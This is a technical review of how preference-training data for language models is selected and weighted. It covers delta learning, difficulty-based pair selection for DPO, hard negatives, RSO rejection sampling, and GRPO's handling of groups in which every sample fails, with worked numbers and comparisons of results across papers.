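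Training on judged responses from many models raised the average benchmark score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, from a base of 38.8. Training on responses to the same prompts from a single pair of models lowered the score by 0.1 points, averaged over several such pairs. Models trained on single-pair data learned to tell chosen from rejected responses far more accurately during training, but this didn't carry over to the benchmarks.

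When the responses came from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, the average gain improved for three of four trained models, in the best case from 0.8 to 2.0 points. This result supports the explanation, although changing the generators also changed the quality of the responses. It may also explain why Olmo 3 did best with a mixture of judged and unjudged pairs. Its developers also reduced one obvious clue by limiting the difference in length between paired responses to 100 tokens in chat data.

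### From two models to one pool

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the gap between two generating models from the gap within a single pair. This distinction matters when applying delta learning to a pool of mostly bad responses. The 0.55 threshold is a difference between two averages, each over 10,000 responses, and individual pairs vary widely around it. GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's response in about a fifth of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. Training can tolerate these reversals because the larger model's advantage outweighs them over many prompts.

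When two responses are drawn at random from one model, the first is on average no better or worse than the second. Only the judge's choices can teach the model which kind of response to prefer, so pairs of bad responses are useful only as far as the judge can tell which is less bad. Yao and colleagues found that language models did at best 20.9% better than chance at ranking wrong answers.

A developer also cannot recreate the threshold by keeping pairs whose responses a judge scores at least 0.55 apart. Averaging 10,000 scores removes nearly all of the judge's random error, but a gap between two single scores contains all of it. Selecting wide gaps therefore favours pairs where the error happened to be large. This may be one reason that He and colleagues saw harm from the widest gaps within pairs, while Geng and colleagues saw only a plateau as the gap between models grew.

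Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of answers that Nemotron-4B gave to 3,500 maths problems. Training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones raised its accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one wrong answer to another raised it to 71.9%. Training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones also helped, so part of the gain did not depend on which answer was correct. That part may have come from differences in the quality of the reasoning, as Lee and colleagues believe, or from some general effect of DPO on such text.

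A developer whose pool contains mostly weak responses can also know which response in a pair is better without labels, by pairing the model's responses with those of a smaller model. Llama 8B gained 0.4 points when it learned to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model in the same family. Using several smaller models would make it harder for the trained model to learn one model's style instead of the difference in quality.

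## Experiments that sort pairs by difficulty, and hard negatives

A developer who already has labelled pairs can choose which to train on and in what order. This leaves the responses and labels unchanged, unlike choosing responses by their position in a sampled pool. Several teams have trained on a fraction of a dataset and matched or beaten the results of training on all of it, but some keep the pairs that others discard.

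### Dropping the pairs that models learn last

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. The researchers counted an unseen pair as learned at the training step after which the model's implicit margin on that pair stayed above 0.4. Across 40 runs (four models, each trained separately on ten subsets), the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order.

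Testing every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so they use held-out loss instead. They split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute each model's DPO loss on the half it hasn't seen. They do this for three random splits and average each pair's three losses. This average correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the average step at which models learned the pair.

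They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easiest to hardest, and on the easiest 50% or 60% alone. Adding the hardest pairs consistently lowered win rates, by 9.4% on average for UltraFeedback. The easiest pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so the benefit came from leaving out the hardest pairs.

The Selective DPO method keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.9% with a Llama-3-8B model, compared with 18.2% for ordinary DPO, and 27.1% with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1%. The figures for ordinary DPO came from Meng and colleagues, so different teams trained the models being compared.

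Dropping hard pairs also hurt maths performance. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 40.7% before preference training to 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of maths pairs, many of which are hard, and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%.

### Too hard, or contradicted by the other pairs?

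Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on a 7,000-pair dataset from Argilla and fitted a curve to ten runs per model. The curves peaked when training used the easiest 64% of the pairs for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. The models trained on the pairs in order from easiest to hardest, so a later peak could also mean that a larger model benefits from more training steps.

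Mislabelled pairs are the obvious alternative explanation. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't prevent the drop in performance. But reversing them all would help only if more than half were wrong. If 30% were wrong, it would make 70% wrong. A better test is to correct only the labels that conflicted with the reward model ArmoRM's scores, and this raised the win rate by only 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. That is fairly good evidence against label errors as the main cause, although ArmoRM will have missed some.

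The examples in the paper suggest another cause. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is in a childlike voice full of giggles and stage directions. In one of the three hardest, the chosen response is effusive, in a similar voice, and the rejected one is the correct answer, "Yes." A model that has learned from other pairs to avoid this voice will prefer the rejected response, contrary to the label. Gao and colleagues consider two of the three hardest pairs mislabelled.

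You can't tell from held-out loss whether a pair is too subtle or contradicts the rest of the data. The loss equals $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the held-out implicit margin, so a loss above 0.69 means the model prefers the rejected response. Deng and colleagues found that models trained only on pairs with strongly negative implicit margins learned them about as quickly as other models learned pairs with strongly positive ones. Limited capacity therefore can't explain why the negative-margin pairs are hard.

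Model capacity is a better explanation for pairs of medium difficulty. Examples around the 60% mark include adding two long numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino, and their labels look correct. A larger model could plausibly learn more from these pairs.

### Narrow rating gaps

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by the gap between the two ratings stored with each pair. They divided UltraFeedback into three bands by this gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates fell as the gap narrowed.

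Their method, MixDPO (a name another 2026 paper also uses), first runs DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, from widest to narrowest. It then fine-tunes the model to imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 pairs with narrower gaps. GPT-4.1 judged the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
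| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO, imitating gaps below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, imitating gaps below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% | – |
| MixDPO, imitating gaps below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% | – |

In this replication, Selective DPO's raw win rate was nearly double that of ordinary DPO, but its win rate adjusted for length was slightly lower. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers, though in their own tests it also raised the length-adjusted win rate.

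MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard. It was also sensitive to the choice of pairs to imitate. When Pang and colleagues used DPO on the narrowest tenth and imitation on the next narrowest, the length-controlled win rate dropped to 8.7%, below ordinary DPO's.

Imitating the chosen responses in narrow pairs, rather than discarding the pairs, raised the length-controlled win rate without changing the raw win rate much. Pang and colleagues think imitation counteracts DPO's tendency towards long answers, which would explain this pattern. Because imitation ignores the rejected responses, the result shows that narrow pairs contain some text worth copying, but it isn't evidence that the comparisons in them are useful. One could test whether the gain depends on using narrow pairs by imitating the same number of chosen responses from wide pairs and leaving the DPO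 stage unchanged.

Mistral-7B scored 38.5% on GSM8K before training, 38.5% after MixDPO, and 30.5% after ordinary DPO. Imitation may therefore preserve skills that preference training would weaken.

Pang and colleagues also trained on 2,000 pairs with tied ratings, in which both responses were good or both were bad. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate was 2.7% after training on the good pairs and 2.9% after the bad ones, both slightly below its starting point. Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. Because tied ratings give no reason to prefer either response, the labels were probably close to arbitrary. The test therefore provides little evidence about pairs of good responses that differ in quality.

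### Keeping large margins, small margins or a mixture

Deng and colleagues also ran their 2,000-pair selection test on UltraFeedback, comparing the top, middle and bottom of two margin rankings. Random selection gave a win rate of 82.9% and the full dataset gave 81.0% on the original AlpacaEval, which uses an older and weaker baseline.

| Pairs kept | Ranked by predicted margin | Ranked by implicit margin |
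|---|---|---|
| Largest positive | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| Closest to zero | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative | 25.8% | 37.0% |

A negative predicted margin means the reward model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Training on pairs with the most negative margins was far worse than training on pairs with margins near zero. Much of the benefit of removing "hard" pairs may therefore come from removing those whose labels disagree with the reward model.

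No single margin worked best on every dataset, so Deng and colleagues combine them. They convert each margin to a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and estimate the probability that the label is right as

$$P=\frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i+\prod_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Combining two values of 0.9 gives 0.99, while combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5, so a pair ranks highly only if no source gives it a very low value. The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent, so if both margins favour long answers, the combined value will be too close to 0 or 1.

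In four tests with Llama-3-8B models, training on the 10% of pairs with the highest combined probability gave length-controlled win rates 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than training on the full dataset. Selecting pairs this way also helped when the model generated new pairs each round. After three rounds, training on the selected quarter of the new pairs gave win rates 2 to 4 points higher than training on all of them.

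The paper argues on theoretical grounds that noisy labels make preferences look weaker than they are, which shrinks the reward model's weights towards zero. Selecting pairs with large margins inflates the weights and can offset this shrinkage, though it may correct too much or too little. With clean labels, there would be no such shrinkage to correct.

Huang and colleagues tested their shortfall rule, which ranks pairs by the size of the predicted margin minus the size of the implicit margin. Because DPO's implicit margins all start at zero, they replace the implicit margin with the difference in average log-probability per token between the two responses, multiplied by a constant, which measures what the starting model already tends to write. Training on the 40% of pairs with the largest shortfall gave length-controlled win rates higher than training on a random 40%, by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B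 and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B.

They ignore the sign of both margins to guard against bad labels. For the mislabelled pair described earlier, with margins of 6.2 and −5.5, subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, which would put the pair near the top of the ranking. Subtracting their absolute values gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. The rule favours pairs for which the language model's margin is close to zero and passes over those for which it is strongly negative, meaning that it contradicts the label.

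Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, measured with a separate model already trained on preferences. They argue that small margins produce larger gradients. But a pair's weight in DPO depends on the margin of the model being trained, so a small margin in another model doesn't give the pair a larger weight at the first step.

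Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed value of the margin, so the most negative margins come first, although they set negative margins aside as undesirable when justifying the method. On four datasets, the selected pairs beat random ones by 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate after DPO. Each difference is small enough to be noise, but all four are in the same direction. Reward models trained on the selected pairs were 1.3 to 4.0 points more accurate on the RewardBench test set than those trained on random pairs.

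They also report beating Selective DPO, but they describe it as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues choose pairs by held-out loss. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better.

### How far the measures explain the disagreement

The table compares length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which are comparable only within a row.

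| Study | Measure of difficulty | Pairs kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out DPO loss | Lowest 50% | 24.9%, against 18.2% for all pairs (Llama-3-8B) |
| Pang and colleagues | Gap between stored ratings | All, with imitation for the narrowest 12% | 14.4%, against 9.4% for DPO on all pairs (Llama-3-8B) |
| Deng and colleagues | Predicted and implicit margins combined | Highest 10% | 19.5%, against 17.3% for all pairs (Llama-3-8B) |
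| Huang and colleagues | Size of predicted margin minus size of implicit margin | Highest 40% | 2.5 points above a random 40% (Llama-3-8B) |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit margin in a separate model | Lowest 10% | 18.4%, the same as for all pairs and 0.9 points above a random 10% (Tulu 3) |

Some of the disagreement comes from describing similar measures in different terms. Since $-\log\sigma(m)$ falls steadily as $m$ rises, sorting pairs by held-out loss gives almost the reverse order of sorting them by held-out implicit margin. Gao and colleagues therefore largely agree with Deng and colleagues, since both favour pairs whose labels a model can predict after training on other pairs from the same dataset.

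A pair's rating gap is a different measure from its difficulty for a model. Two answers with nearly equal ratings may differ in a familiar way, such as tone, that makes the label easy to predict. An answer with a serious arithmetic error may be rated much lower than a correct one, yet a small model may fail to distinguish them. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps for easy and hard pairs overlapped heavily. Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between rating gap and held-out loss, which they call positive. Read literally, that would mean wider gaps go with higher loss, but they treat a wide gap and a low loss as signs of an easy pair.

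Qi and colleagues contradict the others, because they keep the pairs at the end of the ranking that Deng and colleagues found harmful. The disagreement may be partly due to the model that computes the margin. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 pairs from the dataset being sorted, so a strongly negative margin suggests that a pair conflicts with the rest of that dataset. With a separately trained model, it may only mean that the model learned different preferences from those in the dataset.

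The extreme end of the ranking also did poorly in the study by Qi and colleagues. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, reward models trained on the lowest 5% of pairs scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 68.8% for a random 10%. The smaller number of pairs may account for some of the drop, but the study had no random 5% to test this.

A direct test would rank one dataset with both kinds of model, divide each ranking into tenths, and train on each tenth separately. If the most negative tenth did harm only when the ranking model had trained on the same dataset, the choice of ranking model would explain the conflict.

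### When both probabilities fall

Pang and colleagues suspect that DPO does badly on narrow pairs because of likelihood displacement, in which the probabilities of both responses fall. Geng and colleagues also saw both probabilities fall. To see why the DPO loss allows this, suppose a model gives two short responses probabilities of 10% and 8%. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
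|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Result A | 12% | 2% | 86% |
| Result B | 6% | 1% | 93% |

In result A, the chosen response's probability is 1.2 times its starting value and the rejected response's is 0.25 times, a ratio of 4.8. In result B, the factors are 0.6 and 0.125, and the ratio is again 4.8. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit margin is 0.157 in both cases and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.618. The DPO loss therefore doesn't favor A over B, even though in B the model writes the chosen response less often than before and the unrated responses gain 11 percentage points.

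Close pairs may be especially prone to this because they often share text. Suppose two answers to a maths problem have the same opening steps and then differ in one number. The probabilities of the shared opening cancel out of the loss, so training on the pair does nothing to keep them high. After that number, the network processes nearly the same text in both answers, so an update that makes the rejected ending less likely can make the chosen ending less likely too.

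One remedy is DPOP, a modified loss that subtracts $\lambda\max(0,\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)))$ from the difference in log-ratios before multiplying by $\beta$. The extra term is zero in result A, where the chosen response has become more likely, and $0.51\lambda$ in result B. With $\lambda=5$, the loss for B rises to 0.744, which is higher than before training. Imitation is a simpler remedy because it directly raises the chosen response's probability.

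However, the evidence that displacement explains the poor results on narrow pairs is weak. Pang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 9.4%, while three modified losses intended to prevent displacement, including DPOP, reached only 4.3% to 4.6%. Removing the pairs most likely to cause displacement gave 6.2% or 8.1%, depending on how many were removed. If displacement were the main problem, at least one of these remedies should have helped, unless the settings were poor.

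### Hard negatives in face recognition and search

The case for close pairs has a precedent in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items near each other. A face-recognition network, for example, compares a photo $a$ with another photo $p$ of the same person and a photo $n$ of someone else. Its loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ d(a,p)-d(a,n)+\alpha\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two photos in the network's output and $\alpha$ is a required gap. Suppose $d(a,p)$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A stranger at a distance of 1.4 gives a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from that comparison. A lookalike at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1. The lookalike is a hard negative, a wrong item close enough to be mistaken for the right one.

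FaceNet, a 2015 Google paper on face recognition, found that always choosing the hardest negatives could make the network map every photo to the same point. It also warned that mislabelled and poor-quality photos would dominate the selection. It instead used photos of other people that were farther from the reference photo than the matching photo was, but by less than the required gap.

Search systems have a similar problem with missing labels. Suppose annotators mark one passage in a collection of a million as relevant to a query and overlook 20 other relevant ones. If a developer treats every unmarked passage as a negative, about one in 50,000 randomly chosen negatives will be wrongly labelled. The error rate can be much higher among the negatives that a good search system ranks highest, because the features that make a passage look relevant also make it more likely to be relevant. If 15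 of the overlooked passages are among the 50 highest-ranked negatives, 30% of those negatives are wrongly labelled.

Huang and colleagues' rule resembles FaceNet's compromise, since it favours pairs in which the model scores the two responses about equally and avoids those in which it scores the rejected response much higher. Qi and colleagues start with the pairs in which the model most strongly favours the rejected response, which is closer to taking the hardest negatives.

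Easy negatives can also outweigh close ones when a loss compares one chosen response with many rejected ones. Suppose the loss adds up the usual DPO terms for one close rejected response and 30 easy ones. Every comparison starts with a weight of 0.5, so the close one contributes about 3% of the total. When the easy margins reach 3, their combined weight is 1.42, which is still nearly three times the weight of the close comparison if its margin is zero. When the easy margins reach 5, their combined weight is 0.20, and the close comparison has most of the total. This calculation ignores differences in gradient size and direction, which also affect what the model learns.

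*HPS* (2025), short for Hard Preference Sampling, concentrates on the hardest rejected response, meaning the one that scores highest. In its theory, the ideal solution maximises the margin between that response and the best one. A large margin makes sense when the rejected response is harmful but persuasive. In the ten-response pool, though, the hardest rejected response is the good one worth 4, and a large margin would overstate the difference of 1 between it and the best response.

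### What doesn't carry over to open-ended text

In search, a passage usually either answers the query or doesn't, so a second annotator can often correct a false negative. But an open-ended prompt can have many good answers, and a rejected response may be almost as good as the chosen one. More careful labelling may then confirm that the preference is slight or that people disagree.

Similarity is also a less useful guide. A passage that looks like the right one is a natural hard negative, but two essays can be close in quality without resembling each other. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with narrower rating gaps tended to be farther apart in an embedding model, which represents texts as points in space. MixDPO's length-controlled win rate was 8.8% when they used this distance to choose which pairs to imitate, compared with 14.4% when they used the rating gap.

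A search system only ranks passages that already exist. If training pushes a passage down the ranking, others move up, and a developer can inspect them. A language model writes its answer, so lowering the probability of a rejected response can make it more likely to write something that nobody has rated. Reward models only score text and don't have this problem, which may be one reason Qi and colleagues saw clearer gains over random selection with reward models than with DPO.

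Maths and code resemble search more closely, because a developer can often check whether an answer is right. A solution with one wrong step can be a true hard negative even if it is almost identical to a correct one. Checking the answers removes the risk of rejecting a correct one by mistake, but DPO is still prone to likelihood displacement because the two solutions share steps.

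## Rejection sampling when few samples are acceptable

When a pool contains mostly bad responses, a developer can discard those and train on the rest. "Rejection sampling" refers to two ways of doing this. In the first, the developer keeps the best responses and trains the model to imitate them. In the second, the developer accepts responses at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be accepted, so that the accepted set resembles the output of an improved model. The developer then forms preference pairs from that set. Both methods require the pool to contain some good responses.

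### Imitating the best samples

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, tested two forms of filtered imitation. RAFT fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. ReST fine-tunes it on every response above a threshold, here 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Five samples from the ten-response pool are all bad 22% of the time. RAFT would then train the model on a bad response, while a fixed quality threshold would drop the prompt. Dropping it avoids the bad example, but the model then trains only on prompts it can already handle.

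### RSO step by step

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues propose statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) for building preference pairs. DPO is meant to estimate $\pi^*$, the best model under the penalised objective, so they argue that the training pairs should also come from $\pi^*$. The argument is strongest when the network can't represent the true rewards, because the choice of pairs then changes the estimate itself.

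The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a ranking model on human preference pairs to predict which of two responses people prefer.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model.
3. Compare each response with one randomly chosen baseline response. Its reward $r$ is the log-odds that it beats the baseline.
4. Accept each response with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among those not yet accepted. After each pass, remove the accepted responses and recalculate $r_{\max}$. Stop at eight.
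5. Divide the eight into four pairs, label them with the ranking model, and train with the DPO loss.

The acceptance rule follows from the formula for $\pi^*$, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If each sample from the starting model is accepted with probability proportional to that factor, the accepted samples are draws from $\pi^*$. Dividing by $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$ makes the highest acceptance probability one. The table shows the rule applied to the ten-response pool at $\beta=0.5$, the paper's usual setting.

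| Response | First pass | Once 5 is gone | Once 5 and 4 are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 5 | 100% | – | – |
| Worth 4 | 13.5% | 100% | – |
| Each bad response | 0.005% | 0.03% | 100% |

Rejection sampling compares each response with the best one left, so it never rejects everything, even when only bad responses remain. If the candidates include just two good responses, a developer who asks for two gets both more than 99% of the time, a pair that the best-versus-worst rule never produces. A developer who asks for four gets two bad ones as well. If 5% of a model's responses are good, 64 samples contain about three good ones on average, so about five of the eight accepted responses will be bad. The proof that accepted samples follow $\pi^*$ assumes an unlimited number of candidates.

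Rejection sampling accepts every response when $\beta$ is very large and only the highest-scoring one when $\beta$ is near zero. Liu and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 worked best.

### How RSO compared with DPO

The main experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 model. A PaLM 2 model judged T5's responses against reference texts, and human raters chose the best of three responses to each prompt.

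| Training | Summaries, judge | Dialogue, judge | Summaries, people | Dialogue, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 53.8% | 25.0% | – | – |
| ReST | 34.4% | 15.6% | – | – |
| DPO on the original human pairs | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| DPO on pairs of the model's own random samples | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |

According to the judge's scores, most of the gain on dialogue came from using the model's own samples, labeled by the ranking model, and the acceptance rule added only 1.4 points. On summaries, people liked RSO far more than the judge's scores would suggest, but they also ranked the two DPO versions in the opposite order from the judge, so it is uncertain how much the acceptance rule itself contributes. Running a knockout tournament among all 64 samples and training on every match reached 71.1% on summaries, nearly the same as RSO, but used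 63 pairs per prompt instead of four.

Imitation did much worse than DPO on summaries, probably because a model has less to learn from its own samples than from better models' responses.

RSO needs 64 generations and 67 comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues say this takes less than 10% of total training time because it happens only once and runs in parallel.

The comparison between RSO and DPO is now mainly of historical interest, since the DPO baseline learned from pairs of responses that other models had generated. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents RSO as a correction to that mismatch between the training data and the model being trained. Developers now commonly sample from the model they are training, but they usually pair the best response with the worst rather than use RSO's acceptance rule.

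### When every sample fails

In maths and code, a developer can often check whether an answer is right, so rewards can be pass or fail. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight samples will contain no correct answer 66% of the time, and a group of 64 will contain none about 4% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, these figures rise to 92% and 53%.

A group with no success teaches nothing under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning for such tasks. GRPO samples $G$ responses to one problem and gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. If $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation, the advantage of response $i$ is

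$$A_i=(r_i-\mu)/s.$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) With success rate $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers in a group are right or all are wrong is $p^G+(1-p)^G$ (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

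*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a group of equally rewarded responses gives no reward-driven update regardless of their absolute quality, even if all of them are unsafe. In its experiments, the model learned nothing from GRPO on 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000, perhaps because more groups contained responses with different rewards, though nobody counted those groups.

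Uniform groups are common. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with 16 samples each. All 16 answers were wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training, and in about 35% at the end. Many such failures happen because the model has too few attempts. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 26.5% of a set of problems with one attempt, but solved 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts.

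### Sampling until a group is mixed

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025). It generates a group of samples for each prompt, discards groups whose samples all get the same score, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, it raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the paper's changes, but dynamic sampling was added last, and its effect might have been different on its own.

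At a success rate of 5%, about a third of groups of eight responses contain both a success and a failure, so a developer who keeps only those groups generates about 24 responses for every eight kept. *DAPO* reports that this filtering, called dynamic sampling, had little effect on total training time because the model needed fewer training steps. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step and did not reliably improve results. A developer could instead keep sampling the same prompt until it has produced both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples as $1/(p(1-p))-1$, or about 20 at a success rate of 5%.

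Dynamic sampling most often discards hard prompts, the ones the model most needs to learn. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that dynamic sampling increases the average penalty on wrong answers much more than the average reward for right ones. At a 5% success rate with groups of eight, the penalty grows about 3.3 times and the reward hardly changes. The average penalty grows because the discarded wrong answers had no penalty, so removing them raises the average. Positive and negative advantages still add up to zero within each remaining group, so the imbalance may matter less than it sounds.

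Xiong and colleagues draw more samples for hard prompts instead of discarding them. Their method samples up to 32 responses to a prompt, stopping early once it has enough right and wrong ones, and trains on four of them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.6% on maths benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO scored 45.3% with four samples per prompt and 47.3% with 16, while dynamic sampling scored 45.9%. Each training step of their method took 2.8 times as long as a step of four-sample GRPO, or 1.59 times as long with a 7-billion-parameter model. The training data excluded problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

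Reusing earlier correct answers saves compute. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that stops sampling at the first correct answer and, if all attempts fail, substitutes a correct answer from earlier in training. Substitution can't help with a problem the model has never solved.

### Choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty

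A stricter filter also drops prompts whose samples are almost all correct or almost all wrong. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 samples per prompt and kept a prompt's samples only if the share of correct answers fell within a chosen range.

| Groups kept | Average on five maths benchmarks |
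|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
| All except the all-wrong ones | 24.9% |
| All except the all-right ones | 24.2% |
| Mixed groups only | 27.3% |
| 20% to 80% correct | 29.8% |
| 30% to 70% correct | 30.1% |
| 40% to 60% correct | 29.9% |

Removing both kinds of uniform group raised the score by one point, but removing only one kind lowered it by one or two. Differences this small may well be noise. The gain of nearly four points from a narrower range looks more reliable, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved by 2.2 points.

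Bae and colleagues justify the middle range of success rates by measuring how far the ideal trained model is from the starting one. Their lower bound on this distance, $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, is highest when the success rate $p$ is 0.5. But this expression is an approximation that holds only when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta=0.1$, the exact distance peaks at a success rate of 10%, so the theory doesn't always favour a rate of 50%. The experiments are better evidence for the middle range than the proof is.

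Narrow ranges reject more samples. With the 40% to 60% range, training needed fewer steps but could take longer overall because the model had to generate so many responses that were then discarded. For a problem with a 5% success rate, fewer than one group in a thousand would fall in the 30% to 70% range, so the model would almost never train on that problem until training on others had raised its success rate.

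Predicting a prompt's difficulty before generating any responses avoids much of this computation. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), aiming for a predicted success rate of 50% worked better than aiming for 30% or 70% on the number puzzle Countdown. On the same puzzle, *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports more than twice the test accuracy of random prompt selection with groups of four responses, and smaller advantages with groups of eight and 16. Predictions can go out of date, though. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found that many prompts selected on their past success rates had become too easy.

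### Learning from groups that all fail

Other methods change the rewards so that an all-wrong group still affects training, without generating more samples. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary correct answer when computing the mean and standard deviation. In an all-wrong group of eight, every answer then gets an advantage of about −0.35. This pushes the model away from all eight answers without indicating what a correct one would be.

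Feng and colleagues penalise wrong answers more when the model was more confident in them, to make it try other approaches. They measure confidence by the typical probability of each token. In a group of 16 wrong answers, the most confident answer gets a reward of −1/16, and one with half its per-token probability gets −1/48. Subtracting the group's average reward can leave the less confident answer with a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen-2.5-3B, averaged over two runs. The method also changes rewards in groups with both right and wrong answers, so some of the gain may come from those groups rather than the all-wrong ones.

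Uniform groups can also be useful, even though they provide no reward signal. In one task in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), every sample failed in about 90% of groups at first, yet removing the uniform groups made GRPO substantially worse. Training reused each batch several times, and the divergence penalty on those groups seems to have kept the model from drifting too far.

### From pass-or-fail rewards to preferences

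The finding that a uniform group teaches nothing doesn't apply to preference pairs, because someone comparing two failed responses still has to pick one. DPO then trains on that choice, which may be meaningless.

Scores from a reward model create the same risk in GRPO, because they almost never tie and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. *CoRPO* (2025) describes how a failed response can receive a positive advantage for being less bad than the rest of its group. That is useful if the ranking is right, as experiments with pairs of weak responses suggest. But *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that with a noisy judge, the sign of an advantage is reliable only when the true difference from the group's average outweighs the noise. Suppose eight bad responses have true rewards with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation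 of 1. A response whose true reward is 0.1 above the average then gets the correct sign about 54% of the time.

Bae and colleagues extend their argument to scores that follow a bell curve, where their variance replaces $p(1-p)$. A developer could therefore favour prompts whose responses vary most in score. This works only if the scores are accurate, because a judge's errors also add to the variance.

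If 5% of responses are acceptable, a pool of eight contains an acceptable one only about a third of the time, whether a checker or an annotator evaluates it. Sampling more responses to hard prompts should therefore help preference data as well, provided that the judge can recognise an acceptable response.

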